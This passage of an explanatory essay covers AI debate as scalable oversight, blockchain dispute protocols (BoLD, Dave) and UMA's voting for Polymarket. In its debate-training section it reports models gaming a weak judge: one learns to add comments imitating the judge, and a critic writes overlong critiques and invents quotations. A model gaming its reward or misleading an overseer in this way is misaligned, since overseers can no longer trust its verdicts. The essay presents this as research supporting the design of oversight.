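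*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a model judge. In a setup resembling a live appeal, one model proposes an answer to a coding problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is right. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

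Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In one pairing where debate failed, the team reviewed some of the judge's correct verdicts and found that it had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of those reached without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent of those reached with one. This explanation is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings, but a designer can test both conditions before launch.

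Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit. In the pairings where debate helped, further rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged. A live appeal may therefore need only the decision, one objection and a judge who checks that objection.

### Letting the two sides resolve their disagreement

Debaters can also look for the truth together. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, selected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In each of up to five turns, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then judged the result. Averaged over all the conditions, the accuracy was:

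| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger model of the pair | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in ten of twelve conditions, but the judge contributed little. The two models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge almost always accepted what they agreed on, so most errors must have been wrong answers that both models had accepted. Simply following the stronger model would have worked slightly better, although a judge wouldn't always know which model was stronger. Debate did slightly better than collaboration when the judges were stronger.

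Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are sincere. On a ladder, a collaborative round could settle honest misunderstandings, such as which date the 30 days start from, before anyone calls the arbitrator. It suits the wheel dispute less well because the two sides want different outcomes. A random audit should also cover cases that end in agreement, since neither side will appeal them.

### Debate as a way to train models

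Most of the theory concerns training, where the judge's verdicts become rewards that change how the debaters behave. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on maths problems. One model played both debaters, with Alice solving a problem and Bob criticising her solution. A weaker model, which was not itself trained, judged them. It voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

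When the team trained Alice without Bob, she learned to fool the judge, often by adding comments that imitated the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers.

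Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests he won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the team limited their length. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but prevented him from fully explaining subtle errors. When the team weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and errors. Letting Alice reply helped in that case, whereas Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from rebuttals when the models weren't in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) found a worse problem in a similar experiment, where the critic misled the judge more and more even as accuracy rose.

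### Penalising failed challenges in training

In this design, Bob gets no reward if he challenges Alice's answer and every vote goes to her. He also gets none if he concedes and the judge accepts her answer. Since objecting can't leave him worse off than conceding, he has a reason to object to everything. By late in training he rarely conceded, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions.

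A bond would make it safer for Bob to stay silent than to raise a bad objection. If a developer gave him one point for a successful challenge, subtracted two for a failed one and gave him nothing for staying silent, he could expect to gain from a challenge only when its chance of success was above two-thirds. The shop's in-house challenger faces the same threshold.

This remains a proposal. In the closest test so far, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, which did no better than training without a critic. Rewarding Bob based on known answers would stop him from being rewarded for the judge's mistakes, but he learned only slowly when the team rewarded him for leading the judge to the *true* verdict. A developer who plans to use a trained critic as a live challenger should therefore measure how often it objects to correct decisions.

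### How often each use needs the judge

Every debate that produces a training reward needs a verdict. At eight votes per solution, a run with 100,000 solutions would need 800,000 votes. People can't supply that many, so a model has to do most of the judging while people check a sample. Occasional random mistakes may average out over so many verdicts, as long as no single mistake does serious harm, but the debaters learn to exploit systematic ones.

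In live use, the judge rules only after a challenge, but the verdict has to be right in that particular case. If 15 disputes a week reach the arbitrator and each challenger can point to the faulty step, she makes 15 rulings a week. If nobody can find the flaw and the shop uses Li and colleagues' protocol with three levels and a sensitivity limit of 4, she could have to make up to 2,865. The shop would have to give most of those rulings to a model, and the verdicts would be only as good as that model's judgement.

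The theorems also assume that the debaters play the protocol's game well. The shop's agent and the customer's assistant may come from different developers, and possibly neither was trained on that game. *How to Avoid Debate* points out that debate assumes two equally able models, at least one of them truthful. An assistant much weaker than the shop's agent could lose the argument about the wheel even if the courier broke it.

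## Deadlines, delay and floods of challenges

Reruns, debates and human hearings take time, so a designer has to settle what happens to a decision while someone can still dispute it. The system can hold the decision, let it take effect provisionally, or let it take effect at once. The designer also has to set deadlines that a hostile party can't exploit by dragging disputes out, starting more than anyone can answer, or blocking an opponent's reply.

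### While the challenge window is open

A user who moves money from Arbitrum's main network to Ethereum waits about a week, in case somebody disputes the claim behind the withdrawal. The wait protects everyone's money, but it also has a cost, which Arbitrum's guide to dispute economics estimates for October 2024, when the network's bridge to Ethereum held about $3.4 billion. If all users had wanted to withdraw at once and could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere, one extra week would have cost them about $3.27 million.

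A provisional decision takes effect, but a reviewer can still undo it. The suitcase customer went without her $180 during the dispute, which the shop could fix by paying her. It could instead have paid her first and reclaimed the money if it won, though some customers would have been hard to find by then. The provisional outcome should usually be the one that is easier to undo, and undoing it can get harder with time. For example, restoring a deleted post about an election is no longer useful once the vote is over.

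When a decision takes effect immediately and permanently, as when an agent wipes a database that has no backup, a later reviewer cannot reverse it, and a successful challenge can bring only compensation.

### Which decisions can wait for a challenge

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues assumes that developers keep retraining a system on its mistakes after deployment. This is enough only in a *low-stakes* setting, where a few bad decisions can do little damage. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do and k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

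On a ladder, k is the number of decisions an agent makes between a mistake and its correction. If the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a week and the shop takes two weeks to find and fix a repeated mistake, k is 20,000. With refunds of at most $180, the loss can't exceed $3.6 million, which the shop can repay. Finding and fixing the mistake within a day would lower that maximum to about $257,000.

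Speed doesn't help if a single action can do unacceptable harm, because k can't fall below 1. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in such high-stakes settings. They suggest checking actions before the system carries them out, but they are far from confident that this would be enough. Their sketch already includes one such check. An AI agent does research in an offline datacentre, and a second copy of the model, trained as a checker, debates the resulting paper several times. The developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

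Irreversible actions therefore need approval in advance, and a reviewer's silence must not count as approval. Often the designer can make the action reversible instead, for example by having the agent move files to a 30-day archive before deleting them, or pay into escrow until the challenge window closes. Neither approach works when waiting does the damage, as it may for a patient whose insurer has refused urgent treatment. Such cases need a reviewer on call and a provisional outcome that protects the person affected.

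### Stalling with one dispute after another

Suppose an attacker posts ten false claims about the same computation, each under a different name. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*. If the honest party has to defeat the claims one by one and each dispute takes a week, the correct result is delayed ten weeks. If all ten disputes run at once, the delay is one week, but the honest party has to handle them all together. In *Dave*, Nehab, de Paula and Teixeira (2024) trace both options to the original work on refereed delegation and point out that the first allows endless delay, while the second can demand unlimited resources.

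Pitting false claims against each other would save the honest party work, but an attacker could then post the correct result and lose on purpose, like the third cloud firm in the earlier example. Nehab and Teixeira's refereed tournaments of 2022 prevent this with a stronger claim, the *computation hash*, which commits a party to the whole sequence of states in the computation, not just the final one. Each later move must come with a proof that it matches this commitment, so nobody who posts the correct claim can misrepresent it afterwards. Strangers can therefore take turns defending the same claim without trusting each other.

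A dispute about judgement has no computation hash, because nobody can commit in advance to every argument they will make. A designer can still attach the dispute to the decision rather than to the person who complained. Everyone who objects to the same decision then joins one case with one deadline, which a late objector can't reset.

### How BoLD limits the total time

BoLD, the protocol that has settled disputes on Arbitrum's main network since February 2025, lets everyone who supports the correct claim defend it together against all false claims at once. If one defender goes offline, another can make the next move.

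Each claim has a timer that runs while the claim awaits an opponent's reply. Once a claim has gone unanswered for a total of one challenge period, about 6.4 days, the protocol confirms it. An attacker who stalls therefore brings the honest side closer to winning. The worst case is a false claim, or an objection to a true one, that arrives just before the first challenge period ends, because the dispute can then take a second period. Arbitrum's overview also includes two days in which a security council can intervene, for a total of about 15 days. Opening more disputes doesn't extend this limit.

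A flood of challenges raises the defenders' costs. Donno (2024), in *Fraud proofs war*, describes *exhaustion attacks*, in which an attacker tries to win by outspending the defenders. BoLD, Arbitrum's dispute protocol, discourages these attacks by requiring bonds. A party posts 3,600 ETH to propose a result, then 555 ETH and 79 ETH to continue a dispute at the two finer levels of the search. The governance proposal, *AIP*, cut the total for these two challenge bonds from 1,110 ETH to 634 ETH, though Arbitrum's FAQ still lists the old total in one place.

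The bonds shrink from level to level because an attacker who posts many bonds at one level can force the defenders to post as many at the next, and can then stop paying. Each bond has to be several times the one below it to make the attacker spend several times as much as the defenders. Here 3,600 is about 6.5 times 555, and 555 is about seven times 79. Arbitrum calculates that, including transaction fees, attackers must spend $6.46 for every $1 that defenders spend, even when Ethereum fees are very high. A ratio of 1,000 would have required a bond of a million ETH, worth $2.56 billion at the time.

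Only the defenders get their bonds back, but they need the money up front. Nehab and colleagues note that an attacker with about 6.5 times the defenders' funds could exhaust those funds and might then take everything in the bridge. Under the protocol of Optimism, another rollup, the defenders need at least 51 percent of what the attacker is prepared to lose.

### Trading time for money

Tournaments need far less capital because the honest claim faces only a few opponents at a time. In the 2022 version, claims compete in pairs and the losers drop out, so each round roughly halves the number left, and eliminating three million false claims takes 22 rounds. But each round has to last long enough to rule out that the attacker blocked an honest reply, about a week on Ethereum.

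*Dave* spreads that allowance over the whole dispute. In the recommended version, it sorts claims into groups of four, and each claim competes against the other three at once. A claim that doesn't win its group is demoted, and it is eliminated only after 21 demotions. To make an honest claim lose a round, the attacker has to block its defenders for at least eight hours, so eliminating the claim would take a full week of blocking. Rounds can therefore be as short as 18 hours. *Dave* groups claims with similar numbers of demotions, so the attacker can't sacrifice half its claims to keep the others' demotions low.

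Nehab and colleagues compared what an honest party would need to resist an attacker willing to lose 3 million ETH:

| Protocol | Bond | Expenses | Delay | Effect of doubling the false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed tournament, one level | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 22 weeks | one more round, about a week |
| *Dave* | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 5 weeks | about 15 more hours |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 ETH | 3,000 ETH | 1 week | higher costs, no added delay |
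| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 ETH | 461,539 ETH | 1 week | higher costs, no added delay |

Arbitrum uses the three-level version of BoLD. Shoup, who helped design BoLD, objects in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that a blog post promoting *Dave* considered only that version. He argues that the one-level version is the fair comparison because *Dave* also relies on cryptographic proofs to settle the final step. On that basis, *Dave* needs 10 ETH and BoLD needs 4,000, but BoLD finishes four weeks sooner. Nehab and colleagues doubt that one-level BoLD would be practical, because producing the proofs to fight every opponent in parallel would take extraordinary computing power.

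In *BATTLE* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025), competing claims first eliminate each other until one remains, and that claim then faces everyone who objects to it. Its defender starts with few disputes and takes on more in each round, paying for the new bonds with money won from attackers in earlier rounds. If each win pays for one more bond and its costs, a defender who starts with a single bond can fight one dispute, then two, then four, and defeat 1,023 objectors in ten rounds.

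The starting capital stays the same regardless of the number of objectors, but this protects only the party defending a claim. An honest objector who faces many false claims at once needs additional money for each one. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) therefore limits how often a new tournament can open. It also assumes that blocking a message for a whole timed period costs an attacker more than the attacker could gain.

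A slow tournament with small bonds suits ladders where a wrong decision does no harm while it is pending, as with a payment in escrow, because it lets almost anyone take part. BoLD's approach is better where each extra week is expensive and the defenders can raise large sums.

### Keeping an answer out until time runs out

A deadline punishes a party who doesn't reply, whether they refused or were blocked from replying. On Ethereum, whoever assembles the next block of transactions decides what goes into it. An attacker can bribe these block producers to leave out a defender's move until the deadline passes.

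Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, asked how much money each side needs. A defender with a budget D has to get N moves into T blocks. For each block, she offers the producer a fee, and the attacker, who sees the offer, can match it to keep her move out. Only the winner of each block pays. An attacker with budget A can always win if

A ≥ D × (T − N + 1) / N,

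and otherwise the defender can. To stop her, the attacker has to win all but N − 1 of the blocks. Her best defence is simply to offer D/N every time until she has made all her moves.

Suppose the defender has $100 and needs two moves in ten blocks. She offers $50 for each block. The attacker can let one move through but has to block the other nine times, which costs $450. With less than that, the attacker loses. A longer window helps the defender because the attacker has to keep paying, while she pays only when a move gets through.

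Berger and colleagues applied the formula to BoLD, with 50,000 blocks in a week and up to 60 moves. If an attacker would spend $10 billion, roughly the value it could steal, the defenders need about $12 million. They need $5.6 million if 2 percent of block producers ignore bribes and use Ethereum's default software, because blocking a move is about 60 times as expensive in those producers' blocks. They would need less than $1 million if 20 producers could each put the defender's move into a block, because the attacker would have to bribe them all. The model assumes that producers care only about the current block, and it leaves out Ethereum's *base fee*, a charge that rises quickly when blocks stay full.

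If a protocol gave each of 60 moves its own week, a dispute could last more than a year. A *chess clock* instead gives each side one time allowance for the whole dispute. The allowance still has to exceed the delay that an opponent or the system's operator can impose. L2BEAT, which analyses rollups, describes chains built on top of Arbitrum where the operator could delay each move by 24 hours. About 60 moves would then take 60 days, far more than a seven-day challenge period. Arbitrum's remedy gives the operator a limited allowance of delay. An operator who uses it up loses most of the power to delay further moves, and regains that power only gradually by behaving well.

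A shop that runs its own complaints portal has the same power, and it doesn't need to bribe anyone. A customer can miss the deadline because the upload button fails on the last day or because she has to wait a week for her own file. The designer should pause the time limit whenever the shop owes her something, and give her a second way to file that the shop doesn't control and a dated receipt for every complaint.

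### Why a human tier fills up

Blockchain defenders can handle a flood of challenges by running more computers. According to Arbitrum's FAQ, the heaviest computation in a BoLD dispute costs about $2.50 on a rented server. A shop can run more copies of its second-tier model, but it can't add capacity this way for its human arbitrator. If 7.5 percent of disputes reach her, as in the original refund example, she would get 150 cases in a week with 2,000 disputes.

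Suppose she needs 24 minutes for an average dispute, so she can settle 100 in a 40-hour week. Disputes arrive at random and vary in length. In the standard queueing model for this situation, with u as the share of her time in use and s as the average length of a review, the average wait before she starts on a dispute is

s × u / (1 − u).

| Disputes per week | Share of her time in use | Average wait, in working hours |
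|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 80 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 90 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 95 | 95% | 7.6 |
| 99 | 99% | 39.6 |

If a reviewer can handle 100 disputes a week, an increase from 90 to 99 new disputes a week adds a tenth to her work but makes the average wait eleven times as long. Above 100 a week, the backlog keeps growing. At 120, it grows by 20 a week, so after ten weeks a new dispute has to wait two weeks.

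An attacker can therefore do harm without winning any disputes, especially if the deadline also applies to the reviewer. A long queue benefits the shop if refusals become final when the arbitrator runs out of time, and it benefits dishonest customers if late cases end in automatic refunds. BoLD can confirm a claim by timer because its referee doesn't fall behind. On a ladder with people at the top, the parties' clocks should stop while a case waits for a reviewer, and the provisional outcome should stay in place.

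### Complaints that cost almost nothing to write

Many complaint systems are free and rely on the effort of complaining to deter weak cases. AI assistants remove much of that effort. Without a bond, the earlier challenger, who stood to gain $100, needed a 10 percent chance of winning to justify spending $10 worth of her time. If an assistant writes the complaint for ten cents, she needs only a one in a thousand chance. With a $50 bond, using the assistant lowers her threshold only from 40 to about 33 percent, so a bond keeps most of its effect even when complaining takes almost no effort.

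The number of appeals could be large even if every complaint were sincere. People appeal 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials, which amounts to roughly 470,000 appeals a year. If assistants raised that share to half, insurers would receive about two million. If social media users in the EU took 1 percent of their complaints to outside dispute bodies, those bodies would receive about 30 times as many cases as they did in the second half of 2025.

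These are calculations of what could happen, and more appeals wouldn't necessarily be bad. Insurers reversed most of the denials that patients appealed, so some of the new appeals would correct mistakes that now go unnoticed. A designer should check the reversal rate before trying to reduce the number of appeals. If reviewers reverse most of the new cases, the first tier needs repair, but if they reverse almost none, the new appeals are mostly spam.

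### Ways to shorten the queue

A quota limits how many disputes each party can bring. If one marketplace seller files 30 of the arbitrator's 120 weekly disputes, a limit of five brings the total down to 95, and the average wait settles at 7.6 hours. Quotas do little against an attacker with many accounts unless the shop checks identities. They also hurt a seller whom the agent has wronged 30 times. The shop can reduce this harm by letting sellers post a bond to exceed the quota. It should also reserve some of the arbitrator's hours for urgent cases and random audits, so that a flood of disputes can't crowd them out.

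Fees that rise with the number of disputes make challengers pay for the delay they cause others. Arbitrum's largest bond follows the same principle, since it has to reflect what a week's delay costs everyone with money in the bridge. When the arbitrator gets 50 disputes a week, one more each week adds less than an hour to the others' combined waiting time. At 90 disputes it adds 40 hours, and at 95 it adds 190. If an hour of waiting costs a customer ten cents, the right fee is about 8 cents at 50 disputes, $4 at 90 and $19 at 95. The fee works without identity checks because an attacker pays it on every account. But an attacker's disputes can also raise the fee for honest customers, so the shop should refund it to anyone who wins.

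*Batching* settles similar cases together. If 60 of the 120 disputes are about the agent counting from the shipping date, one ruling can settle them all, which leaves the arbitrator with 61 reviews. Batching helps when many people bring sincere challenges, because quotas and fees would turn away good cases. But the cases may differ in some way the shop overlooked, and one wrong ruling would affect 60 people. The arbitrator should read a few random cases from the batch before ruling, and any customer who can point to a relevant difference should get a separate review.

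*Precedent* extends a ruling to cases that haven't arrived yet. Once the arbitrator has decided that the 30 days start at delivery, the second-tier model can apply the rule itself, and the shop can have the agent correct its old refusals without waiting for complaints. People also have less reason to dispute a decision if they can predict the outcome. But attackers can exploit precedent. For example, a seller could open a customer account, bring a weak case against itself and lose on purpose to get a ruling it can use against real customers. Before a ruling becomes a precedent, the shop should publish the question and let other affected people argue it, just as BoLD lets anyone defend the correct claim.

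## When the final reviewers are biased, bought or wrong

Nobody on a ladder can correct the final reviewer, and everyone below her has a reason to predict what she will decide. In Shavell's basic model, nobody appeals a decision that differs from the higher court's expected ruling by less than the cost of an appeal. Suppose the correct refund for the suitcase is $180 and an appeal costs each side $20, but the arbitrator favours shops and would award only $100. If an honest agent awarded more than $120, the shop would appeal and the arbitrator would cut the refund to $100, so the agent's best option is to award $120. Nobody appeals, so the arbitrator never sees the case, and the shop's records don't show that her bias cost the customer $60.

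Challengers adapt to the arbitrator too, because they are rewarded for reversals whether or not the original decision was wrong. A challenger who needs a 40 percent chance of winning will ignore an obvious mistake if the arbitrator reverses mistakes of that kind only 20 percent of the time, and she will dispute a correct decision if she thinks the arbitrator has a 50 percent chance of reversing it. A model trained on these rewards learns to predict the arbitrator's rulings, which is close to learning the truth only if the arbitrator is usually right.

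The best evidence on flawed final reviewers comes from UMA's token holders, who settle disputed bets on Polymarket.

### From a proposed outcome to a vote

Polymarket describes these steps for settling a bet:

1. A proposer posts an outcome and a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the outcome by posting a bond of their own.
3. If nobody does, the outcome stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. If somebody does, a new round of proposals begins.
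4. If somebody disputes the new proposal as well, UMA's token holders vote.

Voters must first stake their tokens, and each token counts as one vote. According to UMA, voters submit their votes in secret during one 24-hour period and reveal them during the next. An outcome needs 65 percent to win. Anyone who votes for another outcome, or doesn't vote, loses part of their stake to the majority.

UMA relies on a *Schelling point*, the answer people choose when they can't confer and each wants to match the others. The truth is the natural choice when the facts are clear, but otherwise voters may settle on another answer, such as the one given by the largest voter or Polymarket.

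### How many outcomes people dispute

Published dispute rates range from 0.2 to 2 percent, partly because they measure different things. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) used blockchain records to reconstruct Polymarket's proposals up to November 2025. People disputed 1,604 of 159,447 proposals, but only 253 of those disputes were against a replacement proposal, the kind of dispute that can send a bet to a vote. Polymarket gave Barron's a similarly low figure for *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026).

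| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UMA, post on its April changes | disputed proposals | 2% |
| UMA, August 2025 | disputed proposals | about 1.3% |
| Nechepurenko, to November 2025 | disputed proposals | 1.0% |
| Nechepurenko, to November 2025 | disputed replacement proposals, as a share of all proposals | 0.16% |
| Polymarket, quoted by Devor in May 2026 | markets that triggered a vote in the past 12 months | 0.21% |

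The dispute rate also varies with the period and the software. People disputed 2.6 percent of proposals on one of Polymarket's older systems and 0.26 percent on the newest, which allows only approved proposers. Nechepurenko warns that these figures don't prove that restricting access works, because the records don't show who could propose at any given time.

Most disputes are about timing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54 percent ended in "too early", meaning somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. Their total is much larger than Nechepurenko's count of disputed replacements, even allowing for the later cut-off. UMA forwards every dispute to its voters, according to its guide, so the total may include votes that only settled the bonds on a first proposal after Polymarket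 had restarted the bet.

### Bad votes and bad proposals in 2025

In March 2025, UMA's voters approved an answer that public evidence contradicted. In a market with about $7 million in trading, people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues report that no qualifying agreement existed when somebody proposed "Yes". A challenger disputed the proposal, as the ladder's design intends, but the voters accepted it anyway, and the false answer was final because no tier sat above them. Polymarket called the episode an unprecedented attack by a large token holder.

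In April 2025, UMA raised the share of votes needed to settle a question from just over half to 65 percent. This makes it harder to force a false answer through but easier to block a true one, because a group with more than 35 percent of the votes can now prevent any result and send the question to another round.

Another dispute that summer involved a market with $237 million in trading on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. Several news outlets had called his outfit a suit, but the market resolved to "No". Liu and colleagues treat this as a different kind of problem, because the rules didn't say clearly what counted as a suit. Better incentives for voters can't produce a correct answer if the question doesn't have one.

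In August 2025, UMA and Polymarket restricted who could propose. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) lists at least 20 proposals in the past three months and an accuracy above 95 percent as the main requirements. The 37 addresses that qualified had made 96 percent of recent proposals, and 99.7 percent of their proposals were correct, compared with 85.8 percent of everyone else's. At those rates, out of 10,000 proposals, the approved group would make about 29 mistakes in 9,600 and the others about 57 in 400.

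UMA says that experienced users deliberately caused some of those mistakes by encouraging newcomers to make bad proposals, which they then disputed for profit. Any ladder that rewards challengers can create this incentive. For example, a challenger could give the shop's AI refund agent a misleading document, wait for the wrong decision and collect the reward for disputing it. The shop should refuse to pay a challenger who helped cause the mistake.

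Anyone can still dispute a proposal. Critics quoted in The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) called the restriction a step towards centralisation and argued that clearer market rules would prevent more disputes. Nechepurenko found that a single address made 66 percent of the proposals on the new system in September 2025 and 45 percent in November. Disputes came from a wider group, with 39 addresses making 64 in November. A small group of proposers is tolerable while many people can challenge them, but the restriction did not address the voters who had approved the minerals deal.

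### Voters who have bet on the outcome

Two newspapers examined UMA's voters in May 2026. The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts, according to Finance Magnates. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. At least one voter had money on the outcome in about one dispute in five.

Barron's found a much higher share. In Devor's random sample of 50 votes, 36 included voters with bets on the outcome, and those voters always voted in line with their bets. A sample of that size puts the true share between roughly 58 and 83 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the Journal's figure. The newspapers may have covered different periods or used different methods to link voters to bets.

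A vote that matches a bet doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who believes the answer is "Yes" may bet and vote that way. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes hadn't changed any outcome. Polymarket said voters have a strong reason not to oppose a verifiable outcome, because they lose part of their stake if they do. But UMA's penalty applies to voters who disagree with the majority, so it doesn't restrain a group large enough to form the majority.

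One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to regularly voting on bets they held. Scout told the Journal that the only alternative to voters with a conflict of interest is voters who don't understand the question. People with money at stake do have a reason to study the rules and the evidence. A ladder can use their knowledge by letting them challenge decisions and argue their case, without letting them judge it.

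A conflict-of-interest rule is hard to enforce among anonymous voters, who can bet from one wallet and vote from another. Lambur told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets are "generally treated with suspicion", but their votes still count. A shop knows who its arbitrators are, so it can require them to disclose their interests and withdraw from affected cases. But the shop takes part in every dispute, while most customers appear only once, so an arbitrator who depends on it for future work has a reason to please it. Fixed terms, pay that doesn't depend on the rulings, and an outside body to assign cases would weaken that reason.

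Random panels limit what a corrupt minority can do. If a quarter of the eligible reviewers are corrupt, they will hold a majority on 16 percent of randomly drawn panels of three, but on only 2 percent of panels of 15. If more than half are corrupt, a larger panel makes a corrupt majority more likely. The draw also has to select people rather than tokens. Otherwise, ten wallets with most of the tokens would usually win most of the seats. UMA would have to check identities to do this, whereas a company that employs its arbitrators already knows who they are.

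### When somebody clarifies the rules during a dispute

In March 2026, about $12 million in bets depended on whether President Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. According to Devor, the market's odds of a "Yes" then rose to 96.5 percent without fresh news, apparently because a voter with about a tenth of the voting power had announced a "Yes" vote on the chat platform Discord. Polymarket declared that credible reports did not agree that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the bet ended in "No".

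UMA keeps votes secret at first so that voters can't copy each other, but voters can still announce their votes. A large voter can gain from an announcement because others want to be on the winning side and may follow it. Trading also continues during the vote, so the large voter can bet before making the announcement. A designer who uses a secret ballot should also forbid announcements and stop trading once voting begins.

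Polymarket's statement may have influenced the voters even more than the announcement. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) notes that Polymarket can't override a vote, but its clarifications can make the result almost certain. The dispute was over a bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket then added a note that confirmation after the deadline didn't count.

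About 98.6 percent of the voting power backed "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). One trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that the voters had no choice because they must follow the rules as Polymarket writes them. A near-unanimous vote in these circumstances shows that the voters knew what Polymarket wanted, but it is weak evidence of whether Polymarket's reading was fair to people who had already bet.

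Agreement among UMA's voters is weak evidence of accuracy, because UMA pays them to agree. UMA has said that its voters agree in 99.6 percent of the cases that reach a vote, and that this shows the system is reliable. But it derives the figure from its estimate that 0.4 percent of *all* proposals face a dispute about accuracy, which doesn't measure how often voters agree or how often they are right.

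Late clarifications are rare. Nechepurenko found official clarifications for 1,350 of 185,550 questions, and most came before anyone had proposed an answer. But disputes tend to arise where the wording is unclear. In June 2026, a market with $345 million in trading stalled over whether an interim agreement with Iran met the market's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covered a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation.

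An online shop could do what Polymarket did. If it is allowed to "clarify" its refund policy after a customer complains, it can decide the case itself, even though the arbitrator appears to. The arbitrator should therefore apply the policy as it stood when the customer bought the suitcase. Any clarification should apply only to later purchases, unless it helps the customer.

### What it costs to buy a verdict

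Suppose UMA's voters have staked tokens worth S in total, and an outcome needs a share α of them to win. An attacker who wants to control the vote without help needs tokens worth αS. UMA doesn't penalise a voter on the winning side, so a successful attacker loses money only if the tokens lose value afterwards. If their price falls by a fraction f, the attack pays whenever the gain G satisfies

G > f × α × S.

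If voters have staked $20 million, the attacker needs $13 million worth of tokens. A 20 percent fall in the price would cost the attacker $2.6 million, so stealing $3 million in bets would be profitable.

UMA argues that a corrupt vote would make its token's price fall sharply, and that voters have to wait a week before they can withdraw their tokens. Liu and colleagues object that the attacker's loss on the tokens doesn't depend on what they gained from a particular bet, and that it doesn't compensate the victims. They compared the money in open bets with voters' stakes for 3,029 disputed markets. In 24 of them, an attacker could have gained more than the full value of the tokens needed to control the vote, so the attack would have been profitable even if the tokens became worthless. These estimates are upper limits, because one attacker could rarely hold every winning bet.

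An attacker may not even need tokens. In 2015, Vitalik Buterin described a bribe that can corrupt a vote for free if voters earn money by matching the majority. Suppose a voter earns $1 for being in the majority and nothing otherwise. The attacker promises $1.10 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. Each voter then faces these payoffs:

| | If the true answer wins | If the false answer wins |
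|---|---|---|
| She votes for the true answer | $1 | $0 |
| She votes for the false answer | $1.10 | $1 |

Voting for the false answer pays each voter more, whatever the others do. If everyone votes on that basis, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attack works only if voters believe the attacker's promise to pay, care only about the payment and don't organise against the attack.

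The briber also has to see how each person voted. UMA's voters reveal their votes after the first 24 hours, so a briber can then check them. A permanently secret ballot would prevent this, but UMA would then need a way to penalise the losing side without knowing who was on it. Reviewers who earn a fixed fee avoid this problem because their pay doesn't depend on how they vote.

Liu and colleagues propose another tier above the vote. Anyone who thinks the voters were wrong could post a bond and ask a trusted reviewer to check. Voters who had backed a false answer would lose their stakes, which would be used to compensate the victims. The system would accept a disputed bet only if the voters' stakes were large enough to make cheating unprofitable, and it would pay voters enough to cover the work of checking. In a simulation with past Polymarket bets, a reward of about $120 was enough for 99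 percent of the bets the system could accept, if checking cost each voter $1 on average. If checking cost each voter $4, the reward was about $480.

The design would have given challengers a way to reverse the minerals vote. But any mistake by the trusted reviewer would then be final. Liu and colleagues also assume that every bet has a clear correct answer, and leave ambiguous bets out of the model.

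### Which problems come from token voting

Anyone can buy UMA's voting tokens, so a rich minority can buy enough to outvote everyone else. A ladder doesn't have to work this way. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) compares today's decentralised betting markets with two designs from 2014, one in which participants vote under threat of a penalty and one in which trusted arbiters decide. Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, decides all its bets itself. A ladder with named, salaried arbitrators is closer to the arbiter design. Nobody can buy a majority of the votes on the open market, but users have to trust whoever appoints the arbitrators.

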